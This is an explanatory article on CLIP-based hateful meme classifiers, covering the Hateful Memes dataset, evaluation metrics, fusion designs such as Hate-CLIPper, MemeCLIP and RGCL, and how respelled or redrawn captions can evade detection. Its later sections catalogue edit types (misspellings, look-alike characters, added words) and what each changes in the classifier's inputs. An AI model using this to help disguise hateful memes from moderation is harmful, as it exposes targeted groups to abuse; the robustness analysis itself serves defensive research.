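# Edited caption text and the evasion of CLIP-based hateful meme classifiers

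## How does a hateful meme classifier use the words in the picture?

A meme is a picture, usually with a short line of text over it called a caption, that people copy, alter and share on social media. A hateful meme uses its caption and picture to attack people for belonging to a group, such as an ethnic or religious one. Platforms receive far more posts than human moderators could look at, so they also run classifiers, which are programs that score how hateful a meme probably is. Many of the classifiers that researchers have built since 2021 use CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and texts into comparable lists of numbers.

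Someone can respell or redraw a few words of a hateful meme's caption so that people still understand it but the classifier doesn't flag it. Whether such an edit works depends on how the classifier receives the words, and it can receive the same caption in more than one way.

The words matter because neither the text nor the picture determines a meme's meaning alone. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives an inoffensive example. "Love the way you smell today" is a compliment over a picture of roses and an insult over a picture of a skunk, although the sentence and the skunk picture are each harmless on their own.

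The skunk meme is mean but not hateful. Kiela and colleagues at Facebook AI define hate speech as a "direct or indirect attack on people based on characteristics" such as ethnicity, religion, sex or disability. They count violent or dehumanising speech, statements of inferiority, and calls for exclusion or segregation as attacks, and they also include mockery of hate crimes. Attacking a terrorist group does not count, and neither does insulting a celebrity unless the insult is based on one of those characteristics. A classifier therefore needs some knowledge of the world as well as a list of bad words. Kiela and colleagues classify memes only as hateful or not hateful. They rejected a third class for merely offensive memes because they thought it would blur the boundary. *Beyond Hate* (2026) revisits that choice by separating uncivil from intolerant speech.

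### The Hateful Memes Challenge

Much of the later research uses the dataset that Kiela and colleagues built around this problem. They filtered more than a million images from public US social media groups down to 162,000 memes, then to about 46,000 candidates. Annotators replaced each picture with a licensed stock photograph that kept the meme's meaning, and rebuilt the meme in a custom tool. Because the tool recorded the caption, every meme comes with a clean text transcript of its caption. Other annotators then rated the new memes for hatefulness.

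The filtering removed most memes that contained slurs, on the grounds that a slur is hateful whatever the picture. Slurs account for 2% of the attacks in the part of the data that the team analysed by type. On a live platform, a meme will sometimes be hateful mainly because of one word, and disguising a word is probably most effective in those memes. The challenge data includes few of them, so it provides little evidence about how classifiers handle them.

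The dataset's distinctive feature was the benign confounder. Where they could, the annotators copied each hateful meme and changed the picture or text just enough to make it harmless. In the skunk example, an image confounder puts the same compliment over a picture of roses, while a text confounder keeps the skunk and changes the caption to "skunks have a very particular smell". Das, Wahi and Li (2020) noticed in *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* that most of the hateful memes became harmless when the caption was changed to describe the picture. The confounders are meant to keep classifiers from relying on shortcuts. A classifier that receives only the caption must give the same answer for the skunk meme and the rose meme, so it gets one of them wrong.

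The dataset has 10,000 memes, of which 10% form the test set. Kiela and colleagues fixed the mix of that test set:

| Type of meme | Share | Memes in the test set | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal hate (changing either picture or caption can make it harmless) | 40% | 400 | hateful |
| Unimodal hate (caption or picture is hateful by itself) | 10% | 100 | hateful |
| Benign text confounder | 20% | 200 | harmless |
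| Benign image confounder | 20% | 200 | harmless |
| Random harmless meme | 10% | 100 | harmless |

Two later papers, *HateProof* (Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues, 2023) and *Text or Image?* (Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues, 2024), get the last column wrong by stating that the confounders are labeled hateful and only the random memes count as harmless. That contradicts the original paper, which defines a confounder as a meme whose label has flipped to harmless. It also contradicts their own numbers. If confounders were hateful, 90% of the test set would be hateful, yet *HateProof* describes that set as fully balanced, and both papers list the whole dataset as 37.56% hateful. The error is probably only in the description, since a share like 37.56% must come from counting the actual labels. Anyone who rebuilt an experiment from the description alone would train the classifier to flag harmless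 memes as hateful.

The challenge also has more than one test set, and scores on the original and the newer one are not interchangeable because the newer one includes memes chosen for being hard. Facebook AI used this newer, "unseen" set to rank the entrants to its competition. According to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), it holds 2,000 memes, some of them confounders that the organisers picked because VisualBERT had misclassified them. The development set, which researchers use for tuning, gained 140 such confounders. That explains why Jin and Wilhelm (2022), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge Next Move*, downloaded 12,140 memes, which is the original 10,000 plus these 2,000 and 140.

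### CLIP, embeddings and OCR

CLIP has two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers whose length is the same for both encoders. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million images from the internet and the texts that came with them, so nobody had to label the images by hand. Each training step takes a batch of N matching pairs, raises the similarity between the embeddings in those pairs, and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched combinations of image and text. The batches held 32,768 pairs. After training, a photograph of a skunk and the words "a photo of a skunk" get similar embeddings, and this holds for a very wide range of subjects.

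CLIP compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is calculated by scaling each embedding to length 1, multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the skunk photograph's was (0.6, 0.8). If the embedding of the text "a skunk" is (0.8, 0.6), the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. If the embedding of "a bus" is (0.8, −0.6), the similarity is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Real CLIP embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

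There are two simple ways to classify a meme using CLIP's embeddings. Zero-shot classification compares the image embedding with the embedding of a sentence written for each class and chooses the nearest, so it needs no training examples for the task. A linear probe keeps the encoder fixed and uses labelled examples to fit a simple classifier to its embeddings. Most hateful meme classifiers instead train an additional network that combines an image embedding and a text embedding to produce one score. This combining step is called fusion, and designs differ a good deal in how they do it.

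The text encoder takes a string as input, but a meme is an image file, so optical character recognition (OCR) software first converts the words in the image into a string. OCR makes mistakes, and a small error rate by character can be a large one by word. If OCR reads the caption "love the way you smell today" as "love the wav you smell today", one of the 28 characters is wrong (about 4%), but so is one of the six words (about 17%).

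### What the scores measure

Researchers measure a classifier's performance with three main metrics, and an edited caption can change one without changing the others. For example, a classifier might give two hateful memes scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless memes scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A platform that flags everything above 0.5 would then flag one hateful meme and one harmless one.

Accuracy is the share of memes that the classifier gets right, here three of five, or 60%. It is easy to understand but misleading when one class is rare. If 10 memes in 100 are hateful, a program that never flags anything has an accuracy of 90%.

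Macro-F1 corrects for that. Each class gets an F1 score, the harmonic mean of its precision (the share of memes put in the class that belong there) and its recall (the share of memes belonging in the class that the classifier found). Precision and recall are both 1/2 for the hateful class, which gives an F1 of 0.5, and both 2/3 for the harmless class, which gives 0.67. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, 0.58. The program that never flags anything would get an F1 of 0.95 for the harmless class and 0 for the hateful class, so its macro-F1 would be only 0.47.

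AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hateful meme gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The five memes form six pairs of one hateful and one harmless meme. The classifier ranks five of these pairs correctly and gets one wrong, where the hateful meme scores 0.4 and the harmless one 0.6, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. Papers often multiply the figure by 100.

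If someone edits the caption of the 0.9 meme so that its score drops to 0.55, the platform still flags it, and accuracy and macro-F1 don't change. AUROC falls to 4/6 because the harmless 0.6 meme now ranks above it. If the score drops to 0.45 instead, AUROC is again 4/6, but the platform misses the meme and accuracy falls to 40%. A moderator therefore can't tell from AUROC alone how many hateful memes an edit would push below a particular threshold.

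Kiela and colleagues recommend AUROC as the main metric for the challenge, and also accuracy because the test set is balanced. *HateProof* and *Text or Image?* report macro-F1. This difference in metrics alone often makes it impossible to rank results from different papers together.

Trained annotators reached 84.7% accuracy on the original test set, which is a rough ceiling for classifiers because people disagree about what is hateful. The models in the 2020 paper all predate CLIP. The best of them, a version of VisualBERT that processes picture and transcript in one network, reached 69.5% accuracy and an AUROC of 75.4. BERT, a language model that received only the transcript, reached 62.8% accuracy and an AUROC of 69.0. The two models that received only the image stayed near 52% accuracy, close to chance. The words were therefore more useful than the image as a single source of evidence,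 even though the dataset was designed so that the words alone would not suffice.

### Three places where the caption can enter

The easiest source of words is a supplied transcript. The Hateful Memes Challenge gives every entrant the text that the annotators typed, so no OCR is necessary. Kiela and colleagues did this to keep OCR noise out of the comparison. It also makes it easy to test a transcript-only edit, in which a researcher changes the string, leaves the picture as it was, and sees whether the classifier's answer changes. This isolates what the text encoder contributes, but someone posting a meme cannot make such an edit because they upload only an image.

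A platform has to make its own transcript with OCR. Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) argue in *Memes in the Wild* that the supplied text makes the challenge look easier than real moderation. When they replaced it with OCR output on the same memes, the F1 score of the text-only BERT model for detecting hate fell from 0.408 to 0.320, with no adversary involved. The *HateProof* experiments also used OCR to extract the text, so that a redrawn edit, meaning a change to the caption in the picture itself, could affect the transcript as it would in practice.

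The caption also reaches CLIP's image encoder as pixels, and the encoder has learned to recognise words to a considerable degree. Radford and colleagues include Hateful Memes among their tests of OCR ability. On that test, a linear probe on image embeddings, with no transcript, reached an AUROC of 77.3, and zero-shot classification reached 63.3. The best AUROC in the 2020 paper on a development set of the same size, 500 memes, was 74.1, from VisualBERT models that had both the picture and the correct transcript. Kirk and colleagues found the same pattern in F1 scores, with 0.556 for a linear probe on CLIP's image features and 0.499 for their best model that combined the picture with a supplied transcript.

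It is safe to conclude that leaving out the transcript does not keep the caption out of a CLIP-based classifier. These two comparisons can't establish that the encoder reads the caption and evaluates it, though that may well be part of the explanation. CLIP was trained on far more images than the older image encoders, so it presumably represents the pictures better too, and neither team reran the probe on memes with the caption erased.

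Many systems take in the caption twice. *TOT* (2023), for example, describes a detector that feeds CLIP both the meme image and the text that OCR extracted from it. Editing only the transcript leaves the original spelling in the pixels, while redrawing the caption in the image changes the pixels and may also change the transcript. Jin and Wilhelm point out that the overall winner of the challenge used OCR to find the caption and remove it from the image, so the part of the system that processed images received a picture without the caption. Readers therefore need to know which copies of the caption a system receives, and which of them the experimenter changed, to interpret a score for "robustness to edited captions".

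### Why the usual remedy for misleading text does not carry over

CLIP can read words in images, so adding text to a picture can make it misclassify what the picture shows. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) calls these typographic attacks and reports that they work against both zero-shot classification and linear probes. In the best-known case, described by the news site The Decoder, CLIP classifies an apple as an iPod when a handwritten note reading "iPod" is stuck to it. The word "pizza" in the picture likewise makes it classify a dog as a pizza. OpenAI traced some of the errors to single units in the network. One unit responds to both piggy banks and rows of dollar signs, so writing dollar signs over a dog can make the model classify it as a piggy bank.

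In all these cases, the task is to identify the object in the picture, and the writing doesn't affect the correct answer, since an apple with a note on it is still an apple. A defender can therefore cover the writing, or train the model to ignore it, without losing anything needed to identify the object.

A classifier that ignored the caption would lose evidence it needs for nearly every hateful meme in the challenge's test set. Without its caption, the skunk meme is a harmless photograph of a skunk. The 40% of test memes that are multimodal hate all depend on the caption, and Kiela and colleagues found that almost all of the unimodal hate was in the text as well. The competition winner who erased the caption from the pixels still kept a transcript of the words.

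Someone can also add an unrelated friendly word to a hateful meme. The word is as irrelevant as the note on the apple, but the defender can't drop all the text, because the rest of it is part of the message. The system would have to work out which words to ignore.

Edits to the caption itself are even harder to deal with than the note on the apple. The note adds a false clue, whereas a caption edit damages a true one. Changing "love the way you smell today" to "luv the way u smell 2day" leaves the joke intact, so the classifier should give both versions the same answer. It should give a different answer to "skunks have a very particular smell", which also changes the words over the same picture. The text confounders in the challenge test only whether a classifier notices that new words have changed the meaning. None of the five types of meme tests whether a classifier's answer holds when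 the spelling changes but the meaning does not.

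## How do CLIP-based classifiers combine caption and picture?

### From ensembles to CLIP features

None of the winning entries in the 2020 Hateful Memes Challenge used CLIP, whose paper came out the following year. *Hate-CLIPper* (Kumar and Nandakumar, 2022) describes Ron Zhu's overall winner as an ensemble, which combined the outputs of four kinds of vision-language transformer, a type of network that processes words and picture together. Zhu also used cloud services and other models to label the people and things in each picture, including people's race and gender, and gave the transformers those labels as extra input. The ensemble reached an AUROC of 84.5 on the challenge's unseen test set. The other top entries also beat the 2020 baselines mainly by combining models or by adding outside data and extra inputs.

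Such transformers usually need an object detector, which finds regions in the picture and describes each one with a list of numbers. Jin and Wilhelm rebuilt another prize-winning system, based on VisualBERT, in which the detector described 100 regions with 2,048 numbers each. The transformer processed these regions and the words of the transcript as one sequence, so words and regions could influence each other in every layer. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* that object detectors make these systems slow to run.

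CLIP needs no object detector, and a researcher only has to train a small network on its image and text embeddings. Kumar and Nandakumar trained and tested each of their models in about half an hour on one GPU. The simpler method performed about as well as detector-based ones in the comparison by Mei and colleagues, where a plain CLIP baseline scored an AUROC of 79.8 on the challenge data and three detector-based transformers scored between 78.7 and 79.7.

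Kumar and Nandakumar also prefer CLIP for a theoretical reason. Models that merge words and picture from the first layer suit tasks such as answering questions about a photograph, where the words describe what the picture shows. The caption of a hateful meme often doesn't describe its picture, so they prefer to encode each separately and combine the results afterwards. This requires the two embeddings to be comparable, which CLIP's training ensures. They accept that CLIP has a similar limitation, since the texts in its training data mostly agree with their images, so they add a small trainable layer, called a projection, after each encoder to adapt the embeddings to memes.

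When they replaced CLIP with an image encoder and a text encoder that had been trained separately, the AUROC fell below 59. This probably exaggerates CLIP's advantage. The text-only BERT model in the original challenge paper reached 69.0, so the separately trained pair was presumably a poor fit for this set-up. The AUROC also fell below 63 when they let training change CLIP's own weights. Most later designs therefore freeze CLIP, leaving its weights unchanged. If a respelled word changes the output of CLIP's text encoder, the small network on top has to classify the meme from the changed embedding.

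### Concatenation adds the evidence up

The simplest way to combine the embeddings is to join them end to end into one longer list, which is called concatenation, and to fit a linear classifier to that list. If v is the image embedding and t is the transcript embedding, the score is

s = a·v + c·t + b

where a and c are lists of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and the dot stands for the same multiply-and-add step as in cosine similarity. The classifier flags the meme if s is above zero. Zia, Castro and Tyson built a classifier of this kind on CLIP in 2021, using logistic regression, which turns s into a probability. Kumar and Nandakumar disregard its scores because 400 of the 540 memes in its evaluation set were also in its training set.

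The caption contributes the same amount, c·t, whatever the picture is, so some sets of memes can't all be classified correctly. Adding a second caption to the skunk meme from the challenge, rude over roses and kind over a skunk, gives an example. The table uses example weights that add 2 points towards "mean" for the skunk picture and 2 for the new caption, with b = −1.

| Picture | Caption | a·v | c·t | Score s | Flagged as mean? | Actually mean? |
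|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| roses | love the way you smell today | 0 | 0 | −1 | no | no |
| skunk | love the way you smell today | 2 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| roses | you smell nothing like this | 0 | 2 | 1 | yes | yes |
| skunk | you smell nothing like this | 2 | 2 | 3 | yes | no |

No other weights would classify more than three of the four memes correctly. The two mean memes contain each picture and each caption once, and so do the two kind memes, so the two pairs must have the same total score. In the table, 1 + 1 and −1 + 3 both equal 2. If both mean memes scored above zero and both kind memes scored below it, one total would be positive and the other negative, so they could not be equal.

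This proof requires exactly two of the four memes to be mean, and those two must share neither picture nor caption. The challenge's confounders don't necessarily form such a set. If the second caption is "skunks have a very particular smell", only one of the four memes is mean, and an additive score can classify them all correctly. For example, the skunk picture and the "love the way you smell today" caption could each add 2 points with b = −3, so that only the meme with both gets a positive score. A linear classifier on concatenated embeddings can therefore handle a single group of confounders, but it's more limited over thousands of memes because the same phrase has to add the same amount in all of them.

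Concatenated embeddings can also go into a network with hidden layers instead of a linear classifier. Such a network can learn that a caption matters only with certain pictures, but it has to do so from the training examples. In Kumar and Nandakumar's experiments on the challenge's original test set, concatenated CLIP embeddings reached an AUROC of 79.9 with one hidden layer and 83.7 with three. Further layers made almost no difference.

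### Hate-CLIPper multiplies the embeddings

Hate-CLIPper, proposed by Kumar and Nandakumar, models the interaction between image and text in the fusion step. After the projections, the image and transcript each have an embedding of 1,024 numbers. Cross-fusion multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, giving a grid of just over a million products. Align-fusion keeps only the 1,024 products of numbers in the same position. A small network then turns the products into a score.

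For the embeddings in the earlier cosine example, (0.6, 0.8) for the picture and (0.8, 0.6) for the text, cross-fusion gives the four products 0.48, 0.36, 0.64 and 0.48. Align-fusion gives only the two products from matching positions, 0.48 and 0.48, which add up to the cosine similarity, 0.96. The classifier therefore gets a separate value for how picture and text agree at each position, and it can weight these values differently.

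With a linear classifier on top, the align-fusion score would be

s = w₁v₁t₁ + w₂v₂t₂ + … + b

and a single product is enough for the four smell memes. Suppose one position of the image embedding is 1 for the skunk and −1 for roses, and the same position of the transcript embedding is 1 for "love the way you smell today" and −1 for "you smell nothing like this". The product is then 1 for both mean memes and −1 for both kind ones.

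Multiplication also makes the effect of a caption edit depend on the picture. Suppose an edit moves the transcript embedding from t to t′. Under linear concatenation, the score changes by c·(t′ − t) whatever the picture. Under align-fusion, the change at each position is multiplied by the picture embedding's value there, so the same respelling could shift the score a lot over one picture and hardly at all over another. Testing an edited caption on a few pictures therefore reveals less about a product-based classifier than about an additive one.

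Align-fusion with three hidden layers gave Hate-CLIPper's best AUROC on the original test set, 85.8. Cross-fusion reached 85.1, but its first layer has a million inputs and so needs over a billion trainable weights, while align-fusion needs five million. The best result was 83.8 for concatenation and 83.4 for an attention-based fusion from an earlier system called MOMENTA.

The two-point gap between align-fusion and concatenation is suggestive but not large. On a test set of 1,000 memes, an AUROC near 85 has a sampling error of about 1.2 points. Choosing the best version by its test score also inflates every design's result. If Kumar and Nandakumar had picked the versions with the best development scores, they would have compared cross-fusion at 85.1 with concatenation at 83.7. Products also beat concatenation by three to four points on the development set, so the advantage on this dataset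 is probably real.

On other datasets, it's much less clear which fusion works best. Kumar and Nandakumar found that all three did equally well on a set of Tamil memes, perhaps because CLIP had never encountered Tamil spelled in Latin letters. On a set of propaganda memes, cross-fusion did best, but align-fusion was slightly worse than concatenation. In *AAST-NLP at Multimodal Hate Speech Event Detection 2024*, El-Sayed and Nasr (2024) classified images about the war in Ukraine that had text in them. Concatenated CLIP embeddings narrowly beat cross-fusion, with F1 scores of 0.854 and 0.845, and a language model that received only the transcript got 0.825. When the words alone are nearly sufficient, modeling their interaction with the picture may add little. Products probably help most on the challenge data because it contains confounders, so results there may not be a good guide to ordinary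 posts.

Kumar and Nandakumar also grouped hateful memes by the products that pushed them towards a hateful score. The memes in one group shared the theme of death, which some showed in the picture and others mentioned only in the words. Other groups had no clear theme, so this is limited evidence that the products stand for recognisable ideas.

### MemeCLIP adds small adapters

*MemeCLIP* (Shah, Shiwakoti and colleagues, 2024) kept the products of image and text features but changed the steps around them. It has become a common baseline, and researchers have also tested it on edited captions.

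Frozen CLIP encoders turn the image and the transcript into 768 numbers each, and a trained projection expands each list to 1,024. Each side then passes through an adapter, which is a small trained network. MemeCLIP doesn't replace the projected list with the adapter's output but blends the two:

F = 0.2 · A(p) + 0.8 · p

Here p is the projected list and A(p) is the adapter's output for p. Because 80% of the result bypasses the adapter, a small training set can't pull the features too far from what CLIP learned. MemeCLIP then multiplies the image and transcript lists position by position, as in align-fusion, and passes the products through one more linear layer.

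The last step is a cosine classifier. It holds one list of weights for each class, "hateful" and "not hateful", and scores a meme by the cosine similarity between its fused list and each class's weights, multiplied by 30. An ordinary linear classifier can learn larger weights for the more common class, which biases its predictions toward that class. Cosine similarity avoids this because it ignores the overall size of the weights. Multiplying by 30 amplifies small differences, so if the two cosines differ by 0.1, the scaled scores differ by 3, which the usual conversion turns into a probability of about 95% for the higher-scoring class. Before training, Shah and colleagues set each class's weights to CLIP's text embedding of "A photo of" followed by the class name.

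Shah and colleagues tested the design on PrideMM, their collection of 5,063 images from Facebook, Twitter and Reddit about the LGBTQ+ movement. Unlike the challenge's memes, these are real posts, and their transcripts come from OCR. They removed special characters and symbols from the OCR output, so the text encoder never received the symbols that people sometimes use in place of letters.

MemeCLIP detected hate with an AUROC of 84.5, averaged over three training runs. Shah and colleagues also tested Hate-CLIPper, which scored 83.1, and a concatenation of CLIP embeddings, which scored 80.5, the same as CLIP's image embedding alone. The picture already contains the caption as pixels, which may be why adding the transcript this way didn't help.

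Adding the parts one at a time raised the AUROC from 80.5 to 81.7 with the projections, then to 83.4 with the adapters, 84.4 with the cosine classifier and 84.5 with the special starting weights. The last gain is smaller than the variation between training runs. Shah and colleagues didn't test the multiplication separately, so these figures don't show how much it contributed to the improvement.

### RGCL trains on the closest counterexamples

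A product lets the classifier respond to a particular combination of words and picture, but training doesn't always make it do so. Mei and colleagues examined Hate-CLIPper's fused embeddings, the lists of numbers from which it computes its final decision, and found that a hateful meme and its harmless confounders often had very similar ones. In three examples, the cosine similarity ranged from 0.70 to 0.91, and Hate-CLIPper misclassified all three hateful memes as harmless. Mei and colleagues chose those examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is. High similarity is to be expected because a confounder shares either the picture or the caption with the original, so one of the two factors in every product stays nearly the same.

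Their method, retrieval-guided contrastive learning (RGCL), trains the embeddings to keep such memes apart. For each training meme, called the anchor, the system searches the training set for two others:

- the most similar meme with the same label, which Mei and colleagues call the pseudo-gold positive
- the most similar meme with the opposite label, called the hard negative, which is often one of the anchor's confounders

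The other opposite-label memes in the same training batch also serve as negatives. After each pass through the training data, the system recomputes the embeddings and searches for hard negatives again, so they remain the memes that currently cause the most confusion.

The loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible, has two parts. One is the standard cross-entropy loss, which penalises a wrong probability for the label. The other is the contrastive loss:

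L = −log [ e^sim(g, g⁺) / ( e^sim(g, g⁺) + Σ e^sim(g, g⁻) ) ]

Here g is the anchor's embedding, g⁺ is the positive's, the sum runs over all the negatives g⁻, and sim is cosine similarity. Suppose there is just one negative and the positive's similarity is 0.9. If the negative's similarity is 0.8, the loss is 0.64. If training moves the negative to −0.8, the loss falls to 0.17. (The cross-entropy part lacks its minus sign in the paper's formula, so anyone who copied it literally would reward wrong answers.)

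RGCL also keeps CLIP frozen. It uses Hate-CLIPper's align-fusion and trains about five million weights in roughly 30 minutes. In the three examples, the similarity between the hateful memes and their confounders fell to between −0.57 and −1.00, and the classifier labeled all nine memes correctly.

On the original challenge test set, RGCL reached an AUROC of 87.0 and an accuracy of 78.8%, averaged over three runs. Mei and colleagues' own run of Hate-CLIPper reached 85.5 and 76.0%. RGCL also did slightly better than Flamingo, an 80-billion-parameter vision-language model that scored 86.6 after further training on the task. The gain over Hate-CLIPper seems to come from the retrieved examples, since leaving out both the positives and the hard negatives brought the AUROC back to 85.5. RGCL also improved other encoders, including a plain CLIP baseline, whose AUROC rose from 79.8 to 83.8.

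The evidence that it helps with confounders in particular is weaker. Mei and colleagues picked 24 confounder memes from the validation data, and accuracy on them rose from 66.7% to 83.3%, or from 16 correct answers to 20.

RGCL's hard negatives train the network to respond strongly when a small change of wording reverses the meaning, but nothing in the loss trains it to give the same answer when only the spelling changes. A respelled copy of a hateful meme could serve as a positive only if somebody had added it to the training set. RGCL might therefore be better than Hate-CLIPper at telling confounders apart and no better, or even worse, at handling respelled captions. RGCL can also classify a new meme by majority vote among the memes it retrieves, which lets an operator update the system by adding examples.

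### Pseudo-words, attention and keywords

ISSUES (Burbi, Baldrati and colleagues, 2023) uses textual inversion, which represents an image as a made-up word, a list of numbers that CLIP's text encoder can process like any other word. Sharma and Patil (2026) explain in *MemeTAG* that ISSUES converts the whole meme image into one of these made-up words. This puts the picture and the transcript in the same form, and a trained network combines them. In Shah and colleagues' tests on PrideMM, ISSUES got an AUROC of 84.2, which is within the run-to-run variation of MemeCLIP's 84.5.

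Jin (2026), in *DARC-CLIP*, replaces the single multiplication with several blocks of cross-attention. Attention normally compares a query with several items and averages them, giving more weight to the items that match best. DARC-CLIP applies it in both directions, with the picture as the query and the transcript as the item, and then the reverse. In Jin's formulas, however, each side is a single list of numbers, so the only item always has a weight of 1, whatever the query is. If the code follows the formulas, each attention step adds a transformed version of one embedding to the other, much as concatenation with a linear layer would, and any interaction between caption and picture has to come from the nonlinear layers that follow.

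The design still did well. Jin reports an AUROC of 88.6 for hate on PrideMM, against 84.5 for MemeCLIP on the same images. Both figures come from PrideMM's validation set, which is 5% of the data, or only about 250 images, so the sampling error is around two points. Jin's run of Hate-CLIPper scored 78.4, compared with 83.1 in Shah and colleagues' paper. The data splits differ, but a gap that large suggests that Jin's baselines may also have been weaker. Unlike Kumar and Nandakumar, Jin unfroze some of CLIP's layers, which raised the AUROC by only 0.1 and made training take 1.3 times as long.

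MemeTAG keeps MemeCLIP's adapters and multiplication but adds a second training task. A vision-language model first writes ten keywords about each training meme's image, and a small network condenses their embeddings into one list of numbers. The classifier learns to label the meme and to reconstruct that list from the fused embedding. On HarMeme, a collection of memes about COVID-19, this second task raised accuracy from 84.4% to 85.5%. Sharma and Patil mention vulnerability to small edits in the overlaid text among the design's weaknesses, and warn that non-standard spellings can also make it flag harmless posts.

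Sharma and Patil describe MemeTAG as a new state of the art on the Hateful Memes Challenge, with an AUROC of 82.2 on the original test set. This is lower than the 85.8 that Hate-CLIPper reported on the same test set four years earlier. MemeTAG ranks first in their comparison only because their own run of Hate-CLIPper scored 76.5, while Mei and colleagues' run scored 85.5, close to the published figure. Sharma and Patil also leave RGCL out of their comparison on the challenge.

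### How the scores compare

The table gives AUROCs for detecting hate. Unless marked otherwise, Hateful Memes scores are for the original test set and PrideMM scores are for the PrideMM test set. "Rerun" means that another team trained the system and measured the score.

| System | Year | Fusion | What is trained | Hateful Memes | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu's ensemble | 2020 | transformers process words and picture together | the transformers | 84.5 (unseen test set) | – |
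| Concatenated CLIP embeddings | 2022 | concatenation | projections and a small network | 83.8 | – |
| Hate-CLIPper | 2022 | matching products | projections and a small network | 85.8 | 83.1 (rerun) |
| ISSUES | 2023 | picture as a pseudo-word, then a combining network | includes the combining network | 79.0 (rerun) | 84.2 (rerun) |
| RGCL | 2023 | matching products | projections and a small network, with retrieved examples | 87.0 | – |
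| MemeCLIP | 2024 | matching products | projections, adapters and a cosine classifier | 81.7 (rerun) | 84.5 |
| DARC-CLIP | 2026 | cross-attention | attention blocks, classifier and some CLIP layers | – | 88.6 (validation set) |
| MemeTAG | 2026 | matching products | projections, adapters and classifier, with keywords | 82.2 | 84.7 |

RGCL scored 87.0, compared with Hate-CLIPper's 85.8 on the same test set, and no later system in the table has a higher reported score there. Zhu's 84.5 isn't comparable with either figure because it comes from the harder unseen test set. MemeTAG's 84.7 on PrideMM is higher than MemeCLIP's 84.5, but the gap is smaller than the variation of about 0.3 between MemeCLIP's own training runs. DARC-CLIP's lead over MemeCLIP is much larger, but confirming it would require a result on the PrideMM test set.

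## How can a small caption edit change the classifier's answer?

The CLIP-based classifiers described so far all compute their score from separate embeddings of the meme image and the transcript. An edited caption can change the answer only by changing at least one of these embeddings, and the fusion step determines how much the score changes. Some edits should change the answer, though, because they change the meme's meaning.

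### Evasion and changed meaning

Suppose a classifier correctly flags the skunk meme as mean, and someone then edits its caption. The table shows how the classifier should label three new versions.

| Caption over the skunk | Characters changed | Still an insult? | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| love the way you smell today | – | yes | flag |
| luv the way u smell 2day | 6 | yes | flag |
| love the way you spell today | 1 | no | don't flag |
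| skunks have a very particular smell | most | no | don't flag |

A classifier is right to stop flagging the meme when "smell" becomes "spell", just as it is with a text confounder, because the edit removes the hateful meaning. Evasion occurs when a classifier flags a hateful meme but stops flagging it after an edit that doesn't change how people understand it. The evasion rate is the share of correctly detected hateful memes for which this happens.

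Many experiments report a broader figure, the flip rate. *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions* (Evtimov, Howes and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the share of memes that a model classified correctly before the edit and wrongly afterwards. The rate also counts harmless memes that the model starts to flag, and those errors don't help someone trying to post hate.

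Both rates are informative only if the edits preserve the caption's meaning, which is hard to check for thousands of captions. Researchers often limit the edit distance instead, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. This is an imperfect substitute, as the table shows, since six changes leave the insult intact and one removes it. Evtimov and colleagues require an edited meme to keep its original meaning in the judgment of human readers, and they limit the edit distance in most of their tests. In one test they removed the limit, which left text without any message a person could make out, so a classifier that let such a meme through would not have missed an insult. They kept that result only as an upper bound on what text edits could achieve.

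Replacing whole words is even more likely to change a sentence's meaning. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, point out that 56.5% of Hou and colleagues' word replacements changed the meaning, even though such methods usually allow only words with similar embeddings. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore edit single characters, and in some tests they also forbid edits that create a new English word. For "smell", that rule would exclude "spell" but allow "smlel".

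How easily people notice an edit is also a poor guide to how much it affects a model. In *Adv-BERT* (2020), ten people looked for typos in 100 texts. They noticed typos more easily in the words that mattered least to the BERT model's output, probably because these were often very common words such as "the" and "it". The model was more sensitive to typos in the words that mattered most. The experiment tested only whether people noticed typos, so it doesn't show how much meaning the typos destroyed.

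Edits to memes are harder to judge than edits to ordinary sentences, because the joke can depend on the exact wording. Changing "Lettuce celebrate" to "let us have a party" over a picture of a salad loses the pun, although the two captions mean much the same. A reader who compares only the captions might accept the paraphrase as faithful, so a fair test would ask people to judge the whole meme before and after the edit.

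### What each kind of edit changes

Systems such as *MOMENTA* (2021) take in the caption both as pixels and as an OCR transcript. The table shows how five kinds of edit affect each input, assuming that someone redraws the caption in the picture and the platform then runs OCR. The entries follow from how the components work, but those for the image embedding are expectations rather than measurements.

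| Edit | Harmless example | OCR transcript | Word pieces for the text encoder | Image embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | love the way you smlel today | changes, unless the OCR software corrects the word | change if the transcript does | changes a little |
| Look-alike characters | l0ve the way you sme11 today | may change, since OCR can output the digit or the letter it resembles | change if the transcript does | barely changes |
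| Added harmless words | love the way you smell today, happy Friday | gains the new words if OCR finds them | the old pieces stay and new ones join them | changes with the extra lettering |
| Paraphrase | your scent is lovely today | changes, usually without OCR errors | nearly all change | changes with the lettering |
| Degraded lettering | the original words, blurred or speckled | may lose or garble words | change only if OCR makes errors | changes, and more so if the damage covers the picture too |

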